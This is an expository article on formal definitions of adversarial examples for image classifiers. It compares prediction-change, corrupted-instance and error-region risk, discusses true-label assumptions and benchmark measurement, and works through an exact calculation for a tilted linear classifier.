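# Formal definitions of adversarial examples and the true-label oracle they assume

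## Classifiers, small perturbations and true labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a network correctly names the animal in a photograph, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the network then names a different animal, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied the effect intensively since 2013 and have developed attacks, defences and theorems, including theorems on whether any defence can work. Much of this work depends on what counts as a wrong answer. An answer is wrong only if it differs from the correct label, and nobody has labelled the image that the attacker has just made.

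### Classifiers and their ordinary error

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns one label, h(x), from a fixed list. Many of the experiments in this field use MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink), and the labels run from 0 to 9. To build h, engineers choose a function with many adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels that people have supplied for a set of training images.

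Some inputs are far more likely to reach a classifier than others, and almost all conceivable images never will. The data distribution gives the probability of each input. For MNIST, it represents the process by which certain people wrote digits and others scanned, centred and scaled them.

Write c for the true labelling function, which gives the correct label c(x) of every input x. The ordinary error e of a classifier is then the probability that h and c disagree on an input drawn at random from the data distribution:

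e = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)].

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call this quantity the risk in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. Nobody can compute it exactly for a task like digit reading, so engineers estimate it on a test set of labelled inputs kept out of training. A classifier that mislabels 150 of 10,000 test images has an estimated e of 0.015. Since e is an average over likely inputs, a classifier with a small e can still behave in any way on inputs that the distribution almost never produces.

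### Distances and the perturbation budget

To call a change small, we need a way to measure how far the changed input x' is from the original input x. Three distances matter here.

- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of a digit moves it by 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.
- The ℓ∞ distance, or max norm, is the largest change to any single value. The same alteration has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1.
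- The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two inputs differ. The strings 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2.

For images, the number of altered pixels is often called ℓ0. These distances can rank the same two alterations in opposite orders. Adding 0.1 to every pixel is a small change in ℓ∞ but the largest possible in ℓ0, while turning 20 white pixels black is a small change in ℓ0 but has the maximum ℓ∞ size of 1.

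An attacker with perturbation budget b may replace an input x with any x' within distance b of it, in a metric the analyst chooses. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that researchers set this bound to preserve the input's meaning. The bound does not always succeed. Their example uses a goldfinch photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and two altered copies, each at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original. In one copy a pineapple has replaced the bird, while the other has random noise that nobody would notice.

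### The observations of 2013 and 2014

Researchers had already studied attacks on simpler classifiers, but modern work on adversarial examples starts with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that small changes to an image could change how a network classified it. They had reasoned that a network that does well on new photographs should be stable under small changes, because a small change "cannot change the object category of an image".

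Given an image x and a label l other than h(x), they searched for the smallest change r, measured in ℓ2, such that h(x + r) = l and every pixel stayed within its permitted range. The exact answer is hard to find for a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the label l (the penalty that training reduces), adjusting the weight until the network returned l. They called the results "adversarial examples" and described them as the product of "imperceptibly small perturbations to a correctly classified input image" that made the network misclassify it.

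The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". On MNIST, one network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.54%, yet an average change of 0.065 per pixel (root mean square, equal to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.8) was enough to reduce its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some fifteen times larger, left the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still received the correct label, so the direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size.

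The effect also carried over between networks trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Images altered to fool a network trained on the first half, with the alteration enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, produced an error rate of 43% on a network trained on the second half. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7%.

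This left them to explain how a classifier can have a tiny ordinary error and also misclassify images right beside nearly every test image, a puzzle that recurs in the later theory. They suggested, as a possible explanation, that the misclassified inputs have extremely low probability, so that a test set seldom or never contains one, yet lie close to practically every input, much as rational numbers lie among the reals. They said that they did not understand this deeply.

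A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described adversarial examples as inputs formed by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to examples from the dataset, which lead the model to a confident wrong answer. They also proposed a simpler cause, which is that neural networks behave linearly enough to share a weakness of linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker raises each of n values by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however large n becomes, so in an image with many thousands of values, many invisible changes add up to a large change in the total.

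The argument gives a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the network's loss on x, computed with the recorded label of x, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient that shows how the loss responds to each pixel. Here ε is the budget b in the ℓ∞ metric. Their demonstration on a photograph of a panda became the emblem of the field. They used GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and an ε of 0.007, which is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image once the network has converted it to real numbers. A radiology review entitled *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the figure with its numbers: the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. More than a decade on, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the problem with a panda.

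On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, the method produced an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout neural network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also disputed the earlier guess that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, like rational numbers among the reals. When they increased ε step by step along the chosen direction, the wrong answers occurred over broad continuous ranges.

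"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies counting "gibbon" as a mistake on the altered panda image by an argument about precision. An 8-bit image already discards differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, and a classifier has no good reason to answer differently when two images differ by less than the camera or the file format can register, at least where the classes are well separated. That argument does not apply to the paper's MNIST experiment, where ε is a quarter of the range from white to black. There the paper relies on the fact that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so a shift of 0.25 either way leaves the strokes visible, and people read such images without difficulty. Both arguments are about c(x'), the true label of the altered image, and neither is derived from the dataset. Neither attack method uses c(x'). The 2013 search uses only the network, and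 the gradient method also uses the recorded label of the original image.

### Why a test set does not contain the answer

A test set pairs some inputs with labels that someone, usually a person, gave them, so it supplies the value of c only at those inputs. There are about 10^1888 possible images of MNIST's size (784 pixels with 256 grey levels each), and MNIST has labels for some tens of thousands of them. An attacker's x' will practically never be one of the labelled images.

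Collecting more data does not close the gap, because the data distribution does not produce altered images. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* by Petersen and Zech (2025) illustrates this with its own panda example. The original photograph is drawn from the distribution of animal photographs. The altered copy is a noise-corrupted version of a photograph, so it lies outside that distribution, yet a human would still classify it as a panda. Petersen and Zech therefore require their "ground-truth classifier", the counterpart of c, to label points that the distribution never produces. Tramèr and colleagues likewise assume that people would agree on a label for many inputs that have probability zero under the distribution of training and test images. Both works also allow for inputs with no proper label, such as an image of pure static, by giving the true labelling function an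 extra value for them.

In practice, researchers assume the missing labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this when they trained a network on altered images to make it more resistant to them. They gave each altered image the label of its original, replacing a human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". With this training, the error rate on gradient-sign images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, where an error is any prediction that differs from the copied label. Copying labels is reasonable as long as the alteration leaves the digit recognisably the same, which it generally did at the perturbation size they used.

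### An altered digit

Suppose x is an image of a handwritten 3 that the classifier labels correctly, so c(x) = 3 and h(x) = 3. An attacker with budget b alters it to produce an image x' for which h(x') = 8. If x' still looks like a 3 with some grey speckle on it, the classifier has made a mistake. If the attacker has closed the two open loops on the left, x' now shows an 8, and the classifier has labelled it correctly. The budget b and the outputs of h are the same in both cases, and only c(x') differs.

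The second possibility occurs at budgets that researchers have used. Tramèr and colleagues made the change in the opposite direction, turning an MNIST 8 into a 3. They searched the training images for the closest 3, allowing small shifts and rotations, and copied across only the clusters of differing pixels they needed. In another case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They made 100 such images by the pixel-count method and showed them to people. For 55 of the images, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original.

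The same images expose a failure that a search for changed outputs would miss, in which a classifier wrongly still returns "3" for the image that has become a 5. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, shows how easily this can happen with a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. The rounding makes the classifier very stable under small ℓ∞ changes, because most of them don't move any pixel across the threshold. The same rounding can make two images that people read as different digits identical, and the classifier must then give both the same label. Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that the term "adversarial example" covers several distinct failures, and they called for precise definitions to separate them.

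When the 3 has truly become an 8, the output h(x') = 8 matches the new true label c(x') but differs from the original label c(x) and from the classifier's earlier answer h(x). According to Diochnos and colleagues, the competing definitions of an adversarial example differ in which of these three values they compare with h(x').

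## Three definitions and when they agree

Diochnos and colleagues gave each of the three comparisons a name.

- Under the prediction-change definition, x' is adversarial if h(x') ≠ h(x).
- Under the corrupted-instance definition, x' is adversarial if h(x') ≠ c(x).
- Under the error-region definition, x' is adversarial if h(x') ≠ c(x'). The error region is the set of all inputs on which h and c disagree, and the attacker tries to move x into it.

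If a 3 is changed until its true label is 8, and the classifier reads it as "8", the changed image is adversarial under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions but not under the error-region definition.

Papers often don't state which definition they use, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. Liu (2026) adds in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* that authors sometimes confuse the definitions, which has led to claims that look contradictory but concern different quantities.

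### Risk and robustness

Each definition gives two measures of a classifier. Adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has an adversarial example within the budget b:

R_PC(b) = Pr[some x' within distance b of x has h(x') ≠ h(x)]

R_CI(b) = Pr[some x' within distance b of x has h(x') ≠ c(x)]

R_ER(b) = Pr[some x' within distance b of x has h(x') ≠ c(x')]

The attacker may always leave the input unchanged (x' = x). With a budget of zero, this is the only option, so the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the ordinary error e. The prediction-change risk is then zero, because x' and x have the same prediction.

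Robustness is an average distance. For each x, let D(x) be the smallest distance at which an adversarial example exists (strictly the infimum, since there may be no closest one). The robustness of the classifier is the expected value of D(x) over the data distribution, with D computed separately under each definition:

Rob_PC = E[smallest distance from x to an x' with h(x') ≠ h(x)]

Rob_CI = E[smallest distance from x to an x' with h(x') ≠ c(x)]

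Rob_ER = E[smallest distance from x to an x' with h(x') ≠ c(x')]

An input that the classifier already gets wrong adds zero to the last two averages, because the attacker doesn't have to move it. If inputs with no adversarial example at any distance have positive probability, the robustness is infinite.

High risk at small budgets means low robustness, and robustness can be computed from the risk at every budget. The risk R(b) is the probability that D(x) ≤ b, and robustness is the mean of D(x), which equals the integral of 1 − R(b) over all budgets b ≥ 0. Hamming distances are whole numbers, so the integral becomes a sum over b = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For example, a classifier with a risk of 0.1 at budget 0, 0.6 at budget 1 and 1 at budget 2 has a robustness of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 changed positions.

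These formulas depend only on whether a nearby x' exists. Diochnos and colleagues stress that finding it may be computationally infeasible, and that the definitions assume an attacker who knows h, c and the data distribution completely. An attack program can therefore give a lower bound on the risk, but an adversarial example may still exist where the program finds none.

### When the definitions coincide

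The three definitions agree under two assumptions. The first, initial correctness, is that the classifier is right about the original input, so h(x) = c(x). The second, truth proximity, is that no perturbation within the budget changes the true label, so c(x') = c(x) for every x' within distance b of x. Liu calls a perturbation "relevant" if it changes the true class and "irrelevant" if it does not, so truth proximity means that every perturbation within the budget is irrelevant.

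Take one input x and any x' within distance b of it.

1. Suppose truth proximity holds. Then c(x) and c(x') are the same label, so h(x') differs from one exactly when it differs from the other. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree on x'.
2. Suppose initial correctness holds. Then h(x) and c(x) are the same label, so h(x') differs from one exactly when it differs from the other. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree on x'.
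3. Suppose both hold. Then h(x) = c(x) = c(x'), and all three definitions agree on x'.

The prediction-change and error-region definitions are guaranteed to agree only when both initial correctness and truth proximity hold. Suppose a classifier reads a 3 as "5" and still reads it as "5" after a harmless change of a few pixels. Truth proximity holds but initial correctness fails, and the altered image is adversarial only under the error-region definition, because the classifier is wrong but its prediction hasn't changed. Now suppose the classifier reads the 3 correctly, and an attacker turns it into an 8 that the classifier still reads as "3". Initial correctness holds but truth proximity fails, and the altered image is again adversarial only under the error-region definition.

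If both assumptions hold for every x that the data distribution produces, the three risks are equal. They never hold quite so fully, since initial correctness everywhere would mean an ordinary error of zero. A short calculation gives the cost of small violations. The corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions can disagree about x only if the classifier gets x wrong, and in that case x itself already counts towards the corrupted-instance risk. Hence

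R_PC(b) ≤ R_CI(b) ≤ R_PC(b) + e.

Truth proximity fails at an input x when some x' within distance b of x has a different true label, and t(b) is the probability that this happens. The corrupted-instance and error-region risks can differ only through inputs where truth proximity fails, so they differ by at most t(b). The prediction-change and error-region risks differ by at most e + t(b).

We know the error term e much better than t(b), because we can estimate e from a test set. For a digit classifier with e = 0.015, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are within 1.5 percentage points of each other at every budget. The term t(b) depends on the true labels of altered images, the metric and the budget, but not on the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, say that the three definitions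 tend to be nearly equivalent in practice, because accurate classifiers are usually right about the original and small perturbations almost never change the true label. This is reasonable for changes of a few grey levels, but much less so for the pixel-count alterations of Tramèr and colleagues, about half of which changed the digit that people saw. If those images are typical, t(b) at that budget is around one half, and the bound allows the corrupted-instance and error-region risks to differ greatly.

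Robustness needs more than truth proximity within b, because it averages the distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example, however large that distance is. Truth proximity cannot hold at all distances, since there are images of other digits far enough from any image of a 3. For an input that the classifier gets right, the three values of D(x) must agree when the nearest misclassified input is closer than the nearest input with a different true label.

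### The cases side by side

Whether x' is adversarial depends on whether the classifier was right about x, whether x' has a different true label from x, and whether the prediction changed. With only two possible labels, say 3 and 8, these three facts determine the answer under every definition.

| Classifier on x | True label | Prediction | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Error-region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
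| right | kept | kept | no | no | no |
| right | kept | changed | yes | yes | yes |
| right | changed | kept | no | no | yes |
| right | changed | changed | yes | yes | no |
| wrong | kept | kept | no | yes | yes |
| wrong | kept | changed | yes | no | no |
| wrong | changed | kept | no | yes | no |
| wrong | changed | changed | yes | no | yes |

The three definitions always agree only where both assumptions hold, in the top two rows. The second row covers the familiar successful attack, such as a speckled 3 that the classifier now reads as "8". Where the classifier was right on the original input but the true label changed, the error-region definition gives the opposite result from the other two. If a 3 becomes an 8 and the prediction remains "3", only the error-region definition counts this as an adversarial example, a failure caused by the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues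 described. If the prediction also changes to "8", only the error-region definition treats it as correct.

Suppose the classifier misreads a 3 as "8", as in the rows for a wrong first answer, and a tiny change to the image corrects the prediction. The altered image is adversarial under the prediction-change definition, even though the change fixed a mistake. It is not adversarial under the other two definitions, but the original x still adds to the risk under both, because the attacker can leave it unchanged.

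With ten digits, a prediction can also be a third label. If a 3 becomes an 8 and the classifier reads it as "5", it is adversarial under all three definitions, although the corresponding row has "no" for the error-region definition. If a 3 remains a 3 but its prediction changes from "8" to "5", it is also adversarial under all three.

### A perfect classifier and a constant one

Suppose h is perfect, so that h(x) = c(x) for every possible input, including inputs nobody has labelled. Its error region is empty, so its error-region risk is zero at every budget. Its robustness is infinite because no perturbation, however large, produces a mistake.

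A perfect classifier (h = c) can still have high risk under the other two definitions, prediction change and corrupted instance. Replacing h with c turns both conditions into c(x') ≠ c(x), as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also observe. Both risks therefore equal t(b), the probability that the attacker can change the true label within the budget.

That probability can be as high as 1. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits and the true label is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Flipping any single bit changes the true label. A classifier that always gives the true label therefore has prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks of 1 when the adversary can flip one bit, and its robustness under both definitions is exactly one bit. Diochnos and colleagues add that correctness and robustness provably conflict in some cases under the corrupted-instance definition.

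The prediction-change definition also has the opposite weakness. A classifier that outputs "3" for every digit image never changes its prediction, so its prediction-change risk is zero and its robustness is infinite, even though it is wrong about nine times in ten. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason against judging a whole network by prediction changes alone. The constant classifier's corrupted-instance and error-region risks can never fall below its ordinary error of about 0.9.

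### Stricter definitions

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) proposed a definition under which a classifier is at fault only for mistakes the attacker caused, and not for correctly following a real change in the input. They were responding to results implying that no classifier can have both high ordinary accuracy and high robustness. People seem to achieve both when they look at pictures, and Suggala and colleagues attributed the conflict to an inexact definition of an adversarial perturbation.

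In their definition, x' is adversarial for x if the classifier was right about the original, the true label has stayed the same, and the new prediction is wrong:

h(x) = c(x), c(x') = c(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x).

Their adversarial risk takes the worst loss over all x' within the budget that keep the true label, subtracts the loss on x itself, and averages the difference over the data distribution. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the classifier gets x wrong, both losses are 1, so x contributes 0. If it gets x right, x contributes 1 when some alteration within the budget keeps the true label but changes the classifier's answer, and 0 otherwise. The subtraction therefore has the same effect as requiring h(x) = c(x).

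Diochnos and colleagues summarise this definition as requiring h(x') to differ from both c(x) and c(x'), with the original risk subtracted. The summary is accurate for two labels, the case Suggala and colleagues treat, because h(x') can differ from both true labels only if they are the same. With ten digits, the two versions can differ. If a 3 has become an 8 and the classifier predicts 5, the prediction differs from both true labels, but the stricter condition c(x') = c(x) fails because the true label has changed.

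A perfect classifier has zero risk under the stricter definition, but so does a classifier that always answers "3". Its answer never changes on the threes it gets right, and the subtraction removes its errors on all other digits. The strict risk therefore has to be read together with the ordinary error. It also leaves out failures of invariance, where the digit changes but the prediction stays the same.

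*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) likewise requires an adversarial perturbation to keep the true label, and notes that the true labelling function therefore has no adversarial perturbation at any input. The definition doesn't require the classifier to be right about x, so it also counts ordinary errors, because a perturbation of size zero is adversarial when the classifier gets x wrong.

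Requiring the classifier to be right about x also settles which of two neighbouring images counts as the altered one. The prediction-change definition cannot settle this because it is symmetric. If x and x' are within distance b of each other and h(x') ≠ h(x), each is an adversarial example of the other. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, raise a related difficulty in their work on probabilistic robustness, which concerns the share of an input's neighbours that a classifier gets wrong, not merely whether any such neighbour exists. They ask whether an original that the classifier misclassifies should count as an adversarial example of a neighbour that it classifies correctly. Their definition requires h(x) to equal the recorded label and h(x') to differ from it, so a misclassified original has no adversarial examples around it. They keep this definition despite the ambiguity.

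Under the error-region definition, whether h and c disagree at a point depends only on that point, and the original x matters only for measuring the distance. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) explicitly separate the error from the original input in *SoK*, a survey of attacks from a security perspective. They assume a function that assigns every input its true label, and they call an input adversarial if someone crafted it to make a model give an incorrect answer. They use the additional term "grounded" for an adversarial example built from an ordinary input.

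### What robust accuracy measures

Experimental papers mostly report robust accuracy, which is one minus the corrupted-instance risk, estimated on a test set. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for a public leaderboard of image classifiers that *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. An attack on a test image x with recorded label y succeeds if it produces an altered copy, within the budget, that the classifier gives any label other than y. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no attack can succeed. *SDM* (2026), which presents a newer evaluation tool, also defines success by comparison with the original's label.

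This quantity needs labels only for the original images. Evaluation begins with the unaltered x. If h(x) ≠ y, the image counts as a failure at once. If h(x) = y, the attack program looks for an x' within the budget with h(x') ≠ y, which is now the same as h(x') ≠ h(x), and it can do this by running the classifier again and again without asking anyone what x' shows. The corrupted-instance risk is thus the sum of two parts:

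R_CI(b) = e + Pr[h(x) = c(x), and h(x') ≠ h(x) for some x' within distance b].

One ranking in the 2021 version of the leaderboard used images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The top network classified 92.23% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 66.56% remained correct under every attack the evaluators tried. Its measured corrupted-instance risk was therefore 33.44%. Ordinary errors accounted for 7.77 percentage points of this, and images that it classified correctly until they were altered accounted for the other 25.67.

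Reported robust accuracy is only an estimate. Computing the exact value is NP-hard for ℓp budgets (a family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞), even for networks with a single layer, which makes it impractical for large ones. Croce and colleagues instead use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. These attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification methods, which prove that no alteration within the budget can succeed, give lower bounds, but these are often far too low. To keep the upper bound close to the true value, RobustBench excludes some kinds of classifier, including those that round their inputs, because rounding deprives gradient-based attacks of a useful gradient and can make a network seem more robust than it is. Mu and Lim warn that an attack may rank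 models in a different order from their true robustness.

The relation between correctness and stability changes when nobody is trying to cause a mistake. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for blur, noise and other common corruptions, where evaluators average the accuracy over fixed types of damage without searching for the worst one. A fixed corruption can repair an error as well as cause one. Liu derives a formula for classifiers that give every label equally often, on data where every label is equally frequent. With A for ordinary accuracy and S for the probability that the corruption leaves the prediction unchanged, the accuracy on corrupted inputs, judged by the original labels, is

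A·S + (1 − A)·(1 − S).

The first term covers right answers that stay the same, and the second covers wrong answers that become right. With A = 0.9 and S = 0.8, the result is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. This interpretation is exact for two labels if the corruption changes right and wrong answers equally often. With ten labels, the second term should be smaller, since a changed wrong answer may well become another wrong answer. Against an attacker, the second term is zero because an attacker never corrects a wrong answer.

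### Why the error-region risk is out of reach

The error-region risk depends on c(x'), the true label of the perturbed input, which is not included in a test set. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the error-region definition as typically not measurable and use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Liu does the same, arguing that the true class is usually not accessible outside the training set.

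Having people label more images helps only in part. If a person labels an altered image a 3 and the classifier labels it an 8, that image is known to be in the error region, and enough such cases give a lower bound on the risk. But showing that an image has no error nearby would require the true label of every neighbour, and according to Mu and Lim, a single MNIST image has more than 10^200 neighbours. An attack program cannot search for these errors directly either. The gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues increases the loss for a known label, but here the true label may change as the image is altered.

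Benchmarks try to keep the true label fixed by limiting the size of the perturbation. Croce and colleagues use limits from the literature, which researchers chose so that the true label of every ordinary input should stay the same within them. If it does, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal, and robust accuracy also measures how often the classifier avoids real mistakes. If it does not, robust accuracy can be too low or too high, and better attacks will not correct it. For example, when a perturbation turns one digit into another, robust accuracy counts the classifier as wrong if it correctly gives the new digit, and overlooks its mistake if it keeps its old answer.

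### What each definition is good for

The prediction-change definition requires no labels, so it can be used on a new input that nobody has labelled. One only has to check whether any alteration within the budget would change the network's answer. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no such alteration exists, often takes one input at a time, and Wang and colleagues note that measures of robustness at a single input usually rely on changes of prediction. These measures show whether the answer is stable, not whether it is right, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

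Researchers who measure a network's performance on a whole test set mostly use the corrupted-instance definition, because they can estimate it with the labels they already have. It can also be the right definition in itself. Diochnos and colleagues explain that the name comes from the classifier's task of finding the true label of the uncorrupted x from a corrupted version. For example, if a payer wrote a 3 on a cheque and a smudge has made it look like an 8, the bank wants its cheque reader to answer "3", even if a person would now read "8". Truth proximity is not needed here. The high risk that the definition assigns to the perfect bit-counter is also informative in such cases, because nobody can tell whether the original string had an odd number of ones if a channel may have flipped one bit.

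That reading is of little use for a theorem that a classifier must make mistakes, because the altered input may have a new correct answer. Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition by default because it is the only one that guarantees, without further assumptions, that h(x') is wrong. They accept that the other definitions may serve as approximations when nobody knows the true label of x', but they keep the definition of risk separate from the methods of estimating it. Even in simple learning problems, they found large differences when they computed all three robustness values for the same classifier.

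## One classifier measured under each definition

By the previous section's bound, the prediction-change and error-region risks of one classifier differ by at most e + t(b). This allows a very large gap when the attacker can change true labels within the budget. The gap can be computed exactly for two simple problems, one with a flat boundary between two classes of points in space and the other with rules on strings of bits.

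### A perfect linear classifier

Suppose each input x is a list of n independent numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. The true label c(x) is +1 if the first number, x₁, is positive and −1 if it is negative. The attacker's budget b is an ℓ2 distance. The two classes meet at the hyperplane x₁ = 0, so the distance from x to the boundary is |x₁|.

Let h be perfect, so h = c. The attacker can change the prediction on x when the boundary is within reach, that is, when |x₁| ≤ b. Since x₁ has the standard normal distribution,

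R_PC(b) = Pr[|x₁| ≤ b] = 2Φ(b) − 1,

where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most b. The risk is 38% at a budget of 0.5, 68% at 1 and 95% at 2. The corrupted-instance risk is the same, because h(x) = c(x) everywhere. The average distance to the boundary, which is the robustness under both definitions, is √(2/π), or about 0.80.

The dimension n determines how small these changes are relative to the input, though it does not appear in the figures. A typical x has length √n, which is 28 for an MNIST image (n = 784). A change of length 1 is then less than 4% of the input's length, yet it reverses the answer on 68% of inputs.

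All these reversals are correct, because the true label reverses at the same place. The classifier is perfect, so its error-region risk is 0 and its error-region robustness is infinite.

### The same classifier, slightly tilted

Now rotate the classifier's boundary by a small angle θ in the plane of the first two coordinates, and leave the truth where it was:

h(x) = sign(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ).

The error-region risk of this classifier follows in four steps.

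1. The classifier and the truth disagree in two thin opposite wedges between their boundaries. The direction of the point (x₁, x₂) is equally likely to be any angle, and the wedges cover an angle of 2θ out of 2π, so the ordinary error is e = θ/π. A tilt of one degree gives an error of 1/180, or 0.56%.
2. Halfway between the two boundaries runs a third hyperplane M, on which x₁ cos(θ/2) + x₂ sin(θ/2) = 0. It bisects the wedges, so all of M lies in the error region except the points with x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the two boundaries cross.
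3. The distance from x to M is |z|, where z = x₁ cos(θ/2) + x₂ sin(θ/2). The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so z again has the standard normal distribution.
4. With probability 2Φ(b) − 1, then, x is within distance b of M, and the attacker can move it straight onto M and produce a mistake.

Hence R_ER(b) ≥ 2Φ(b) − 1 for every tilt, however small. At budget 1 the risk is at least 68%.

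The true value is hardly larger. Outside the wedges the plane consists of two large sectors, one on each side of M. Cut each in half along the line perpendicular to M and rotate the four pieces by θ/2 towards M, which closes the gap. Rotation preserves Gaussian probability, and a point's old distance to the wedges becomes its new distance to M. So the inputs outside the wedges add at most 2Φ(b) − 1 to the risk, the wedges themselves add θ/π, and

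2Φ(b) − 1 ≤ R_ER(b) ≤ 2Φ(b) − 1 + e.

| Measure | h = c | h tilted by 1° |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0 | 0.56% |
| Prediction-change risk at budget 1 | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Corrupted-instance risk at budget 1 | 68.3% | 68.3% to 68.8% |
| Error-region risk at budget 1 | 0 | 68.3% to 68.8% |
| Error-region robustness | infinite | 0.79 |

The tilt barely changes the first two risks. The error-region risk is discontinuous at θ = 0. As θ shrinks towards zero, the ordinary error shrinks with it, but the error-region risk at budget 1 stays above 68% until θ is exactly zero, when it drops to 0. An ordinary test set cannot reliably distinguish a tiny tilt from none. A tilt of a hundredth of a degree causes one error in 18,000 inputs, and a test set of 10,000 has a 57% chance of containing no errors. A perfect classifier therefore has no error-region risk, but a very accurate one can still have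 a high risk.

A tiny error does not always raise the risk this much. A classifier that agrees with c everywhere except that it answers −1 when x₁ > 4 has an ordinary error of 0.003%. Its error-region risk at budget 1 is the probability that x₁ > 3, which is only 0.13%. The tilt is worse because its wedges run through the middle of the distribution, whereas this error region is a half-space far out to one side. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the classical result that, for Gaussian inputs, a half-space has the lowest risk of any error region with the same ordinary error. This gives a lower bound on the risk for any error region.

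### Which of these errors keep the true label

There are two kinds of mistakes on M. Suppose h and c agree on an input, and we move it towards the nearer wedge. For half of the inputs, the path crosses the classifier's boundary first, so the prediction changes while the true label stays the same, as in the familiar kind of attack. For the other half, it crosses the true boundary first, and the classifier wrongly keeps its old prediction.

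One might object that only the first kind deserves the name of adversarial example, as under the stricter definition of Suggala and colleagues. The discontinuity survives the objection, though the number falls. An input of the second kind can still reach a label-preserving mistake by going around the line where the boundaries cross, into the opposite wedge, and for a tiny tilt the distance is √(x₁² + x₂²). This is at most 1 with probability 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39% (here e is the base of natural logarithms). The strict risk at budget 1 therefore approaches the average of 68% and 39%, about 54%, as the tilt goes to zero. Petersen and Zech, who also require the true label to stay the same, prove a qualitative version for any distribution with positive density everywhere off the true boundary. Once the two linear classifiers differ, and unless they are exact opposites, inputs with adversarial examples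 have positive probability at every budget. (If they are exact opposites, the classifier is wrong about every input, and their definition needs a correct first answer.)

The discontinuity does go away under a still narrower definition. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if it changes the prediction and leaves the true score unchanged, the score being the number whose sign gives the label. Here the score is x₁, so the attacker may not touch the first coordinate at all. The useful direction that remains is x₂, and a step of length b along it moves the classifier's own score by only b sin θ. Their general formula then gives the probability of a consistent attack as

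2Φ(b sin θ) − 1.

At budget 1 this is 1.4% for a tilt of one degree and 14% for ten degrees, and it falls to zero as the tilt does. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that preserving the score is a stricter condition than preserving the label, so their measure is a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks.

The difference between 1.4% and 54% comes from attacks that push an input close to the true boundary without crossing it. An input moved from x₁ = 0.9 to x₁ = 0.001 keeps its label but loses nearly all the evidence for it. Whether a classifier should answer correctly there depends on the application, and for images I doubt anyone could say what the unchanged score would be.

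### Rules on bit strings

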